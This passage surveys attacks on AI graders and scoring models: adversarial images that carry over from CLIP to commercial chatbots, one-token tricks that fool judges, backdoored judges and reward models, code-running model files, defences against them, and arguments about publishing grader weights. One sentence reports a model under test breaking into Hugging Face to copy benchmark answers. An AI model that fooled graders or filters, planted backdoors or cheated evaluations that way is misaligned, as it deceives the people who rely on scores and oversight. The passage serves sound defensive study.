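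This result means that the metric's scores stopped tracking the damage, which is a weaker finding than score inflation. The team also ignored the sign of the correlation, so an attack that steadily raised the score would have produced a strong correlation and counted as a failure, even though a cheat would want that outcome. The paper does show one example in which VSFA rated a visibly damaged video above the clean one.

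On VSFA, an attack that queried the metrics directly did better than the best version of the CLIP attack, with a correlation of 0.335 against 0.404 (lower is better for the attacker). The CLIP attack did better on the other two metrics, and it needed no queries to the target.

### CLIP as a surrogate for commercial models

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) transferred image attacks from CLIP to commercial chatbots. For each of 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, they changed the source by at most 16/255 per pixel, over 300 steps, until it scored as similar to the target on three public CLIP models. They then asked a commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target. The attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5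 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Commercial model | Success with three CLIP models | Success with one CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14% |

Letting the models reason before answering hardly changed these results, probably because the error occurs when the model processes the picture. Open models were not always easier to fool. The attack succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, far less often than on any closed model in the table.

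In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested a stronger attack on newer models. They added two other public image models to the three CLIP models and kept the same limit on pixel changes. The attack succeeded 55.7 to 61.4 per cent of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 per cent on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, cleaning the pictures first reduced the success rate from 85.5 per cent to an average of 68.8 per cent across six cleaning methods, and to 58.7 per cent with the best one.

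These attacks also work through ordinary chat windows. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants.

### A changed description and a raised grade

None of these tests on commercial models measured scores. They show that a private model can mistake one subject for another, but a contestant on a leaderboard needs the model to give a higher score to a picture of roughly the right subject. When Wang and colleagues measured scores directly, their attack raised the scores GPT-5 gave by less than one point.

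The two results are compatible because the attacks were so different. Wang and colleagues used one surrogate and half the perturbation budget, and they aimed at the answer "Yes" instead of at a target picture. AttackVLM also had little effect in their tests, but it almost never succeeds in Yuan and colleagues' tests either, so its failure is weak evidence about newer methods that aim at a target picture.

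A contestant could try to turn one kind of attack into the other. If the prompt asked for a blue chair and the generator drew a red one, the contestant could alter the submission to match a good picture of a blue chair. A judge that classified the result as a blue chair would presumably give it a higher score. This would be harder in one respect than turning a pizza into elephants, because the attack has to carry over the exact detail that was wrong, here the color, and a description can count as similar without that detail.

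To get past a safety filter, an attacker may only need to change how a model describes a picture. If a private model describes a violent picture as a kitchen, a filter that relies on this model will probably let the picture through.

### What makes an attack carry over

The clearest factor in whether an attack carries over is a shared image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into features. Many multimodal models use CLIP or a close relative. As Jain and colleagues explain, a model that reuses a pretrained encoder inherits its weaknesses, and the wrong features then pass to every later stage. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which uses altered pictures to make AI agents ignore price limits, includes a small test on different encoders. The attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52 per cent on the related EVA-CLIP, and 45 and 39 per cent on two encoders from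 outside the family. The paper gives these as rounded figures from a preliminary test, but they suggest that a different encoder gives partial protection.

Similar training data and architecture probably help attacks transfer too. Raina and colleagues give both as reasons to expect their phrases to transfer, though some phrases still worked when the surrogate, FlanT5, had a different architecture from the target judges. No experiment covered here varies the training data while keeping the design fixed, so the contribution of training data is unknown.

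How well an attack transfers also depends on what the model has to judge. Gotin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on quality metrics transferred poorly, and suggest that these metrics depend on texture and noise, which each model handles differently. Models that name objects depend more on content, which different models interpret much more similarly. This could be one reason descriptions have been easier to change than grades.

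Using several surrogates makes the largest measured difference. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length r, and that all the private parts are at right angles to one another. An attacker who averages the gradients of M surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the private ones. The cosine similarity between this average and the target's own gradient is

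1 / √( (1 + r²/M) × (1 + r²) )

If r is 3, the cosine is 0.10 with one surrogate and 0.16 with three. It can't exceed 0.32 with any number of surrogates, because the target has a private part that the surrogates don't share. Small improvements in direction add up over 300 steps, which may be why success rates rise so much more than the cosine does.

Real surrogates also share flaws that the target lacks, and averaging can't remove those, so the gains from adding more models should shrink quickly. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks built on single surrogates succeeded against GPT-4o 13 and 16 per cent of the time, two surrogates together reached 41 per cent, and four reached only 45 per cent. Two of the studies above allow a similar comparison, because both teams ran the same three older attacks on GPT-5.4. The attacks succeeded 23.4, 27.3 and 37.9 per cent of the time with Yuan and colleagues'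 three CLIP models, and 21.9, 29.6 and 38.3 per cent of the time with Jia and colleagues' five models.

Better attack methods helped more than those two extra surrogates. Jia and colleagues calculate each step from several copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, which discourages changes that work only under one set of conditions. Without this, average success across six commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues instead weaken the finest patterns in the gradient, which they expect to be the most specific to the surrogate. This improved the attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but made it slightly less effective on Gemini 3 Flash.

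How well an attack carries over also depends on how much the image is changed. In Yang and Zhou's experiments, an independent classifier detected almost nothing of the target in images altered by at most 4/255, whichever encoder they were built on. At 16/255, it detected much more of the target in images built on encoders trained to resist attack than in images built on ordinary CLIP. A developer who publishes a hardened encoder to protect graders may therefore also give attackers a better surrogate, although none of these studies tested such images on a commercial judge.

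### What private weights still protect

The number of queries required was a weak obstacle for the null model. The search used 3,840 gradings, about as many as five ordinary AlpacaEval runs of 805 each. A limit low enough to stop the search would also stop ordinary users, as with reward scores sold for training. A cap would do more against attacks that start from scratch, such as the 558,000-image search that produced CLIPMasterPrints without gradients.

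A model provider that monitors queries could notice thousands of requests to grade nearly the same text, but the provider usually does not run the benchmark. An attacker can query GPT-4 from an ordinary account, and the benchmark's maintainers see only the finished submission. If the attack is developed entirely on surrogate models, the provider has no such queries to notice either.

A company can replace a private model without announcing it, which would probably disable a string of tokens tuned to the old version. Replacement does much less against transfer attacks, which don't depend on that version. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 69.6 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5 and somewhat less on GPT-5.6, but its success rate on Google's Flash models rose from 77.6 per cent on version 3.5 to 81.2 per cent on version 3.7. Benchmarks that name a dated version of the judge, as AlpacaEval does,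 also lose much of the benefit of unannounced replacement.

Private weights don't keep published grading templates secret, and Zheng and colleagues' test with paraphrases suggests that hiding the exact wording would help little.

Some tricks need no search. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges answers with no content, some just a punctuation mark, and measured how often the judges accepted them as correct. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon up to 35 per cent of the time, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the highest error rates from such tricks at 80 to 90 per cent, across open and closed judges. It also describes an attack that inserts emojis into harmful text, which reduced detection by an average of 12 per cent across ten judges, including GPT-4 and Claude. For one type of harmful text, the detection rate of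 ShieldLM, an open judge, fell from 71.9 to 3.5 per cent.

How well a judge resists attacks depends a lot on the model and setup. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on ten judge models and found no model family that was consistently robust. The standard attacks had little effect on PAI-Judge, a deployed judging service, but an attacker who knew the service well might do better.

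## Altered copies of scoring models in open repositories

An attacker can also upload an altered copy of a public scoring model instead of manipulating the inputs. Anyone who grades or trains with that copy gets the attacker's scores. For example, a user of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, might pick a stranger's compressed version of a judge model because it fits on a cheaper graphics card.

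A malicious copy of a scoring model can contain a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input and then gives the score the attacker wants. The file can also carry a program that runs on the user's computer when the model loads. This second attack has nothing to do with scoring, so an attacker could disguise the file as any kind of model.

### A judge that rewards a secret word

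*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to mark answers from 1 to 5, and altered 10 per cent of the training examples so that it would associate a rare word with the top mark. A second model, the one being evaluated, put that word in every answer. The tampered judge and a clean one then both graded the second model's answers to the 80 prompts of MT-Bench.

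The effect depended on how much of the training data the attacker controlled. In the table, agreement is the share of answers without the trigger that the judge marked the same as GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, did. The clean judge's agreement was 42.5 per cent.

| What the attacker controls | Average mark, clean judge | Average mark, tampered judge | Share of top marks, tampered judge | Agreement, tampered judge |
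|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3% | 55.0% |
| Their text and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Text, marks and which examples to alter | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Someone who uploads an altered judge controls everything about it, so the last row applies here. GPT-4o-mini gave the same contestant an average of 1.61, which suggests that the answers were poor and the 4.90 was due to the secret word. When the team tampered with only 1 per cent of the examples, the judge still gave the top mark 81.2 per cent of the time.

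An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this backdoor, because agreement rose from 42.5 to 45.0 per cent, a difference of two answers in 80. With so few answers, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so the test could have detected only a large drop.

Other versions of the attack were easier to notice. A trigger based on sentence structure, which is harder to spot in an answer than a strange word, raised the average score from 1.77 to 4.71, but agreement fell to 25.0 per cent. A tampered judge meant to pick the better of two answers chose the attacker's answer 95.0 per cent of the time, up from 22.5 per cent, but its agreement fell from 78.8 to 53.8 per cent.

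The best-hidden backdoor was in a small Llama safety classifier that screens prompts. The trigger raised the share of unsafe prompts the classifier labelled as safe from 45.0 to 82.9 per cent. The backdoor left the classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged at 92.7 per cent.

Unlike altered pictures and null models, this attack works only if somebody adopts the attacker's judge. Leaderboard maintainers choose their own judge and probably download it from its developer. A company that compares chatbots privately, using whatever copy of a judge was convenient, looks like an easier target.

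### Reward models that pass the backdoor on

Deleting a tampered reward model may not undo the damage it has done. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) built a text reward model whose preference for harmless answers over harmful ones reverses when a trigger word appears in the prompt. A chatbot trained on its scores learns to give harmful answers when the trigger appears, and continues to do so without the reward model.

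In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tampered with 2 per cent of the training pairs for two image scorers, one built on CLIP and one built like ImageReward. One goal was to make the scorers prefer pictures with strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The clean scorers preferred the picture with strawberries a little over half the time, and the tampered ones did so at least 98 per cent of the time. Across six such goals, the tampered scorers favoured the picture the attacker wanted in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

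The team then used the CLIP and ImageReward results to study how training on tampered preferences affects a generator. After reinforcement learning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew strawberries for 89.8 per cent of the fruit prompts, up from 6.3 per cent, and blood for 92.6 per cent of the traffic-accident prompts, up from 4.7 per cent. An attempt to turn cats into cartoons failed, probably because the generator almost never drew a cartoon cat for the scorer to reward. On ordinary prompts, the generator's CLIPScore and PickScore changed by less than 1 per cent, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the tampering.

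The attacker in Duan and colleagues' study contributes training data rather than a finished scorer. Someone who controls the whole model file should be able to plant a preference at least as strong. Published weights also helped the data attack, because the team used a public image encoder to disguise the tampered pictures. Human reviewers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the disguised pairs as odd. Six statistical filters each caught fewer than 7 per cent of them when set to reject 1 per cent of clean pairs.

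### Removing a backdoor

Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on the judge that gave an average mark of 4.90. Showing it five worked examples of good grading lowered the average only to 4.65. Further training on clean data lowered it to 2.79. The best repair was to average the judge's weights with those of a second judge, which the team had trained from the same base model to compare pairs of answers. The merged judge gave an average mark of 1.62 and no top marks, and its agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8 per cent.

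Merging worked in this experiment even though both judges had backdoors. Tong and colleagues think that averaging dilutes the backdoor. However, a user needs a second judge with the same base model, and the merged judge is a new model whose scores may not be comparable with published ones. An attacker who expects users to merge judges might also find a way to make the backdoor survive.

Another repair works on the model's internal state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter reward model whose preferences can be reversed by one word in the prompt because 10 per cent of its training data was tampered with. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On a set of conversations about harmful requests, a classifier using these features detected reversed preferences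 with 92.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.3 per cent for one using the raw internal state. Suppressing the suspicious features restored the right preference in 95.1 per cent of the reversed cases and kept it in 95.6 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Both the classifier and the suppression method were trained on examples that contained the trigger. A user who has just downloaded a judge model doesn't know whether it has a trigger or what the trigger is.

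### Files that run code

Many models come in pickle files, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain code that Python runs while loading it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of their layout. Hive Security explains that since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader accepts only number arrays and other safe types by default, though users can turn this protection off.

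Repositories also scan what people upload. Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners beside each file, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear there too. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 another of these scanners had checked 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The company counts any code that could run, whatever its purpose, so most of these files may not be attacks.

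In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models and recorded what each one did to the computer. People had uploaded the models to three sites between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of those they tested from that site. Two were real malware, and the others were presumably demonstrations or tests. One piece of malware gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had been online undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it out.

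Four existing scanners recognised 29, 56, 80 and 93 per cent of the 41 files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, recognised 56 per cent. The 41 files are those that Ali and Case's own tool caught, so the percentages exclude any files that every tool missed.

Safetensors and malware scanners don't protect against a backdoored judge model, because its file contains only weights with altered values and loading it runs no malicious code.

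### Experiments and real cases

No tampered scoring model has been found in real use, and all the backdoored judges and reward models described above come from experiments. But security firms have documented malicious model files on Hugging Face since at least 2024, according to The Next Web (2026).

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Scanners that look for harmful code would not find a backdoor in the weights, and the usual tests of a judge might show normal results. But attackers have little need for this method while altered pictures and null-model answers can raise scores without getting anyone to adopt a new judge.

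### Versions, hashes and signatures

The simplest precaution is to download the scorer from its original developer and pin the version. Without pinning, a download normally fetches whatever file is in the repository that day. Pinning ensures that every download fetches the same file, even if someone later uploads a different one, but it doesn't show that the pinned file was sound to begin with.

A cryptographic hash can show whether a copy is exact. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the check is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If an attacker's page supplies both the file and the hash, they will match, so the user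 has to get the hash from the original developer.

A developer can sign the hash of a model file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors, because a developer could unknowingly train on tampered data and then sign the result.

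### Comparing a copy with the original

Hashes also reject harmless copies. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors changes the hash even if every weight stays the same. A user who has the original can settle the question by subtracting one set of weights from the other:

difference = weights of the copy − weights of the original

If a copy differs from the original only in file format, subtracting one set of weights from the other gives zero everywhere. This check requires the original weights, so publishing them helps users detect altered copies as well as helping attackers make them. Compressed copies are harder to check because compression rounds almost every weight. Users who need a compressed copy are safest compressing the original themselves.

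Tanveer's experiments on general language models show how much a reference copy helps in detecting tampering. One backdoor changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or 0.0002 per cent. On eight test prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position. But comparing the two models' weights exposed the change. The most heavily altered row's difference from the original was 226 standard deviations above the average for all rows, and the alarm threshold was 3.

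A difference from the original doesn't prove bad intent. In the same study, a harmless fine-tuned model reached 14.1 on this measure, and one with a backdoor reached 14.6. Any difference is reason enough to reject a copy that the uploader claims is exact, but if the uploader claims to have improved the judge, the user still has to find out what the changes do.

Without the original to compare against, Tanveer's scanner had to search for suspicious behaviour. It labelled four of five tampered files as backdoored, and the fifth, along with all 17 clean files, as suspicious. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same files, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

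*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied updates to a small code-writing model, some of which contained a backdoor that made the model's code send web requests to the wrong address. A script wrote a one-page summary of the difference between the original and updated weights. A language model that read this summary flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and only 7 of 320 clean ones. In an earlier test, a language model could analyse the weights directly. When given both a backdoored and a clean version of the same update, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Without the clean version, it caught 2 of 17.

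The summary detected none of the 48 adapters, which are small sets of added weights that modify a model. Comparing the outputs of the two models worked better. Bulut ran the original and the update on six ordinary tasks and gave the language model a list of the words that the update had made more likely. The language model then flagged 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters, even though none of the tasks contained the trigger.

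Someone could check a copy of a scoring model with a method similar to Bulut's, by running the copy and the original on a few hundred ordinary inputs and comparing their scores for each input. An exact copy run with the same settings should give almost identical scores. This is a much stricter test than average agreement with another judge, which the tampered judge in *BadJudge* passed. However, it hasn't been tried on tampered scorers, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the check.

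## Proposals for what to publish and what to withhold

Developers of scoring models must decide whether to release the weights, and benchmark operators must decide how much of their grading to reveal. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's early success, argues for releasing reward models. A good reward model requires many human ratings, so a free one would make it cheaper for every company to train its chatbots to behave well. Outside experts could also improve an open model. For example, the post suggests that ChatGPT may miscount syllables in a haiku because few poets rated its training examples. According to the post, release would probably add little danger, because chatbots get most of their abilities from training that happens before a reward model is used.

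The post also argues on political grounds that if AI systems learn their values from reward models, the public should be able to see those values and help choose them.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter feared that other developers would overoptimise against a released model and that a backlash would follow. Overoptimisation can also happen with a private model, since Ban and colleagues saw quality fall when they trained against their own unreleased reward model. But a release lets many more developers make the same mistake, including some who won't check their results with human raters.

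The same commenter suggested releasing the trained chatbots instead. However, anyone who has both a trained chatbot and the model it started from can recover part of the reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the mathematics. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then

reward = c + k × log( P_trained(answer) / P_start(answer) )

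where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the answer, k is a positive constant, and c depends only on the question. Because c cancels out when comparing two answers to the same question, the ratio ranks them as the reward model would. Real training stops short of the maximum, and the ratio is unreliable for very improbable answers, so the recovered ranking is rough.

Another commenter compared the danger to search-engine optimisation, in which people write web pages to suit a ranking system instead of readers. With a public reward model, people could phrase dishonest claims in whatever way the model scores highly. The bad but readable answers that Adv-RM found suggest this would work. But Adv-RM and TOMPA needed only scores, so a developer who withholds the weights and sells the scores is still exposed to such attacks.

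A further comment proposes an open scorer for training and a hidden one for testing. This helps only if the two scorers have different flaws. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv2, its PickScore and ImageReward scores rose too, so a hidden test using those two scorers would not have exposed the damage.

A hidden scorer also becomes less reliable as people use it more. Suppose its average scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A developer who submits ten equally good versions and reports the best one gains about 0.8 points by luck, and one who submits 100 gains about 1.3. The operator therefore has to limit submissions as well as hide the weights.

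### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who argue for openness often borrow a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should be secret. By analogy, a grader that fails once people see its weights was never secure, and hiding the weights only delays the failure. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues quote a similar warning from Braverman and Garg that information about a secret classifier is "bound to leak over time".

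For the analogy to work, some part of the scorer has to act as the key. A good key is easy to replace, and an attacker must guess it exactly, which for a 128-bit key means finding one value among about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A scorer's weights have neither property. Replacing them means training a new model, and an attacker can often manage with a rough substitute, as shown by the attacks that carried over from public models to commercial ones.

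Random processing is easier to change. For example, a grader could crop each picture at random so that the attacker doesn't know exactly which part the scorer will receive. But Wang and colleagues' attack regained most of its effect once they optimised it for random crops.

Hidden test questions are easy to replace and hard to predict, and they stop developers from memorising answers, but they don't fix the scorer's weaknesses. A contestant could submit an image generator that contains a copy of the public scorer and runs PGD on each picture after reading the prompt. The null model also won on benchmarks without using the questions.

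The operator could also choose among several scorers at random. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer and co-authors in which the evaluator announces two ways of weighting its performance measures and then picks one at random. Under some conditions, including that contestants dislike risk, this works better than any fully transparent scheme because contestants have to spread their effort. With scoring models, the benefit depends on how much the scorers' flaws overlap. An even random choice between two scorers cuts the expected gain from an attack that adds 10 points on one and nothing on the other to 5, but it doesn't help against an attack that fools both.

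None of these fully works as a key, so the principle is a weak argument for publishing every scorer's weights. It is more useful as advice on testing. Anyone who runs a private grader should attack it with full access to its weights before relying on it, because outsiders may find a close enough substitute.

### An audit of every possible word

Open weights let outsiders look for faults that a developer missed or chose not to report. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers then repeated the test with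 "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

The reward models' rankings differed more than expected for models with the same purpose. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom". The choice of base model explained 27 per cent of the variance in how the ten rankings differed. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer.

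The team also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the human ranking agree on the order of a random pair 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for two models and 50 per cent by chance.

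One disturbing difference was that "Black people" ranked about 203rd of some 7,500 items among humans but averaged 6,591st across the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content taught the models to avoid words for identity groups. In a search on one model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which suggests that the model penalises any mention of the word. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and one-word answers have no context, but a chatbot trained on these scores could learn the same avoidance.

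The vocabulary test needs only scores, but three questions to a Gemma-based model take about 768,000 of them. The TOMPA attack used the same number, so a query limit strict enough to stop it would also stop the audit. A provider could exempt approved researchers, and Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* argued that giving researchers access would help companies make their models more robust. But the provider would then be choosing its own auditors.

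To find longer answers, the team used gradients, as an attacker would. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token for the "greatest" question was "LOVE", which scored 4.6. The gradient search found a three-token answer, "LIFE" with some punctuation, that scored 9.4.

The 2026 follow-up traced the Love and Freedom difference to the base models. Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions, which asked for things like the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities, before any training on preferences. When they trained new reward models on both bases with identical data, the difference was hard to remove. Outsiders could do this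 research only because Meta and Google had released the base models' weights.

### Repeating and repairing a score

A published scorer also lets readers recompute a reported result, which matters when a one-point difference can change a ranking. Outsiders can repair it too, as Croce and colleagues did when they hardened CLIP by training a copy of its image network. Netflix repaired VMAF publicly, so anyone could check which formulas had changed. Only the owner can repair a private grader, and everyone else has to trust the owner's account of it.

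### Why open weights differ from open code

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that openness makes AI models safer in the way it makes software safer. People write code to be readable, so many reviewers can find its bugs, but reading a language model's weights reveals little about its behaviour. Reviewers also can't easily confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because repeating the training gives different weights and few organisations could afford to try.

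Fixing a flaw is also harder. Zingg and colleagues report that light repairs, such as extra safety training, aren't robust, and that a lasting repair would probably require retraining the model. Meanwhile, attackers can start using the weights immediately.

Their argument concerns language models in general, but it fits CLIP better than VMAF. VMAF is close to ordinary software, and Li could trace its inflated scores to two formulas and cap them. With CLIP, new attacks regained much of their effect after Freiberger and colleagues' repairs. Zingg and colleagues also worry that users can strip out a model's safety training. This matters less for a scorer, since a contestant who alters a private copy doesn't change the official grade. An altered copy that other people adopt is more dangerous, but checks against the original can catch it.

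Zingg and colleagues treat weights, training data and training code as separate choices rather than recommending a single level of openness. But these choices affect one another. If a developer withholds a reward model's weights but publishes its preference data, an attacker can more easily train a close surrogate.

Because developers can't recall published weights, Casper and colleagues include staged release among the methods that need more research. In a staged release, the developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and changes the plan if necessary before publishing the weights. The delay is a drawback, however, if people start to rely on the scorer before outsiders have examined it.

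### What AILuminate publishes and withholds

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, already combines open and hidden graders. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and measures the share of unsafe answers. An ensemble of language models judges the answers, and people check a small percentage of them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grading.

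MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions, the guidelines for judging answers, the grading formula, the software that runs the test and 1,200 of the practice prompts. It keeps the official prompts secret, along with a reserve of replacements, the exact models in the ensemble, the data used to tune them and the rule that combines their verdicts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

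| Test | Prompts | Grader | Can developers publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open models such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, practice set | Open models such as Llama Guard | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, practice set | Private ensemble | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | Private ensemble | Yes |

That page calls the practice prompts public, but Ghosh and colleagues write that the full set is available on request, and MLCommons says the same in its announcement of the demo set.

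The ensemble is secret because a developer could otherwise attach it to a chatbot as a filter and block every answer it marks as unsafe. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and the ensemble misses a tenth of them. With the filter, the official score would show no unsafe answers, but the true rate would be 0.2 per cent, twice the limit for the top grade. The chatbot would still be safer than without the filter, but it would probably also refuse many harmless requests, because MLCommons designed the ensemble to miss few unsafe answers even if that meant more false alarms.

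The matching prompt sets help detect chatbots that developers have tuned to the practice prompts. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, its practice and official results should rarely differ by more than about 0.36 percentage points by chance when the same ensemble grades both. A practice result that is better by much more than this would suggest tuning.

Outsiders can't recompute an official grade. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and a chatbot's error range can span more than one grade. Most grades depend on how a chatbot compares with open models that the same grader ensemble has scored, which offsets some of the error. But without the ensemble, outsiders can't measure how much error remains for a particular chatbot.

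In *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), MLCommons also plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish between chatbots. It proposes sending human reviewers the cases that are difficult for the ensemble, reporting how much of the prompt set people have validated, and keeping the methods public and the prompts private.

Truong and colleagues recommend a similar division for benchmarks in general. Their model is the SAT, a US college admissions test. Its publisher keeps the questions secret but documents what the test measures and how well it predicts college grades. They warn that people have less reason to trust a private benchmark if its operator also sells services to the companies it grades. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. They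 can do this without releasing the prompts or the grader.

### Hiding prompts from the model's owner

Testing a private chatbot usually means sending secret prompts to the company that runs it, which could log them and later train on them. In 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tested a way to avoid this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how they ran a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure enclave, which uses hardware to isolate a computation from whoever operates the computer. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the answers.

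One of the tests used reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that staff at AVERI, one of the evaluators, graded the answers. Both sides still had to trust hardware from Intel and NVIDIA, and the test ran on Google's own cloud. A similar enclave could hold a private grader and prove to contestants that the same file had graded all of them, though the pilot didn't include this.

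Operators also have to guard whatever they withhold. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and copied the solutions to the benchmark it was taking. *Learning to Cheat* (Doyhenard, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt "to cheat the evaluation".

### What each safeguard costs outsiders

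Operators can make a grader harder to exploit in several ways, but some of them make results much harder for outsiders to verify.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating private graders | Old grades, if the operator releases retired graders | After each grader retires |
| Public ensemble | Every grade, by running all the models | Immediately |
| Private ensemble | No grade directly | Never |
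| Delayed release | Every grade, by running the released grader | After the contest |
| Human spot checks | The checked outputs, if the operator publishes them | Immediately |

Rotating graders makes it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's unless the operator regrades the older systems. It also gives little protection if the new grader is closely related to the old one. For example, Wang and colleagues' attack kept most of its VQAScore gain on a larger Qwen model.

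Checking a grade from a public ensemble of five equally sized models takes five times as much computation as checking a grade from one. Attackers can also download all five and optimise against them together. A private ensemble makes this harder, but outsiders then have to rely on the operator's own figures for the ensemble's error rate.

Delayed release keeps the grader secret only while it is in use. The operator can publish a hash of the weights before the contest and the weights themselves afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the weights haven't changed and recompute the grades. But each contest needs a new grader, and one trained in the same way will probably share many of the old one's flaws.

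Human checks don't depend on the grader. A person is unlikely to rate a picture higher because of an invisible pattern, or to prefer gibberish to a good answer. If the operator publishes the outputs, outsiders can repeat the check with their own raters, though they have to pay for it.

Small random checks often miss rare failures. If 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no unsafe answers, and finding none shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. Operators can find more errors for the same money by checking outputs with unusually high scores or outputs on which several graders disagree. But they have to publish how they chose the sample, because outsiders can't otherwise use it to estimate the overall error rate.
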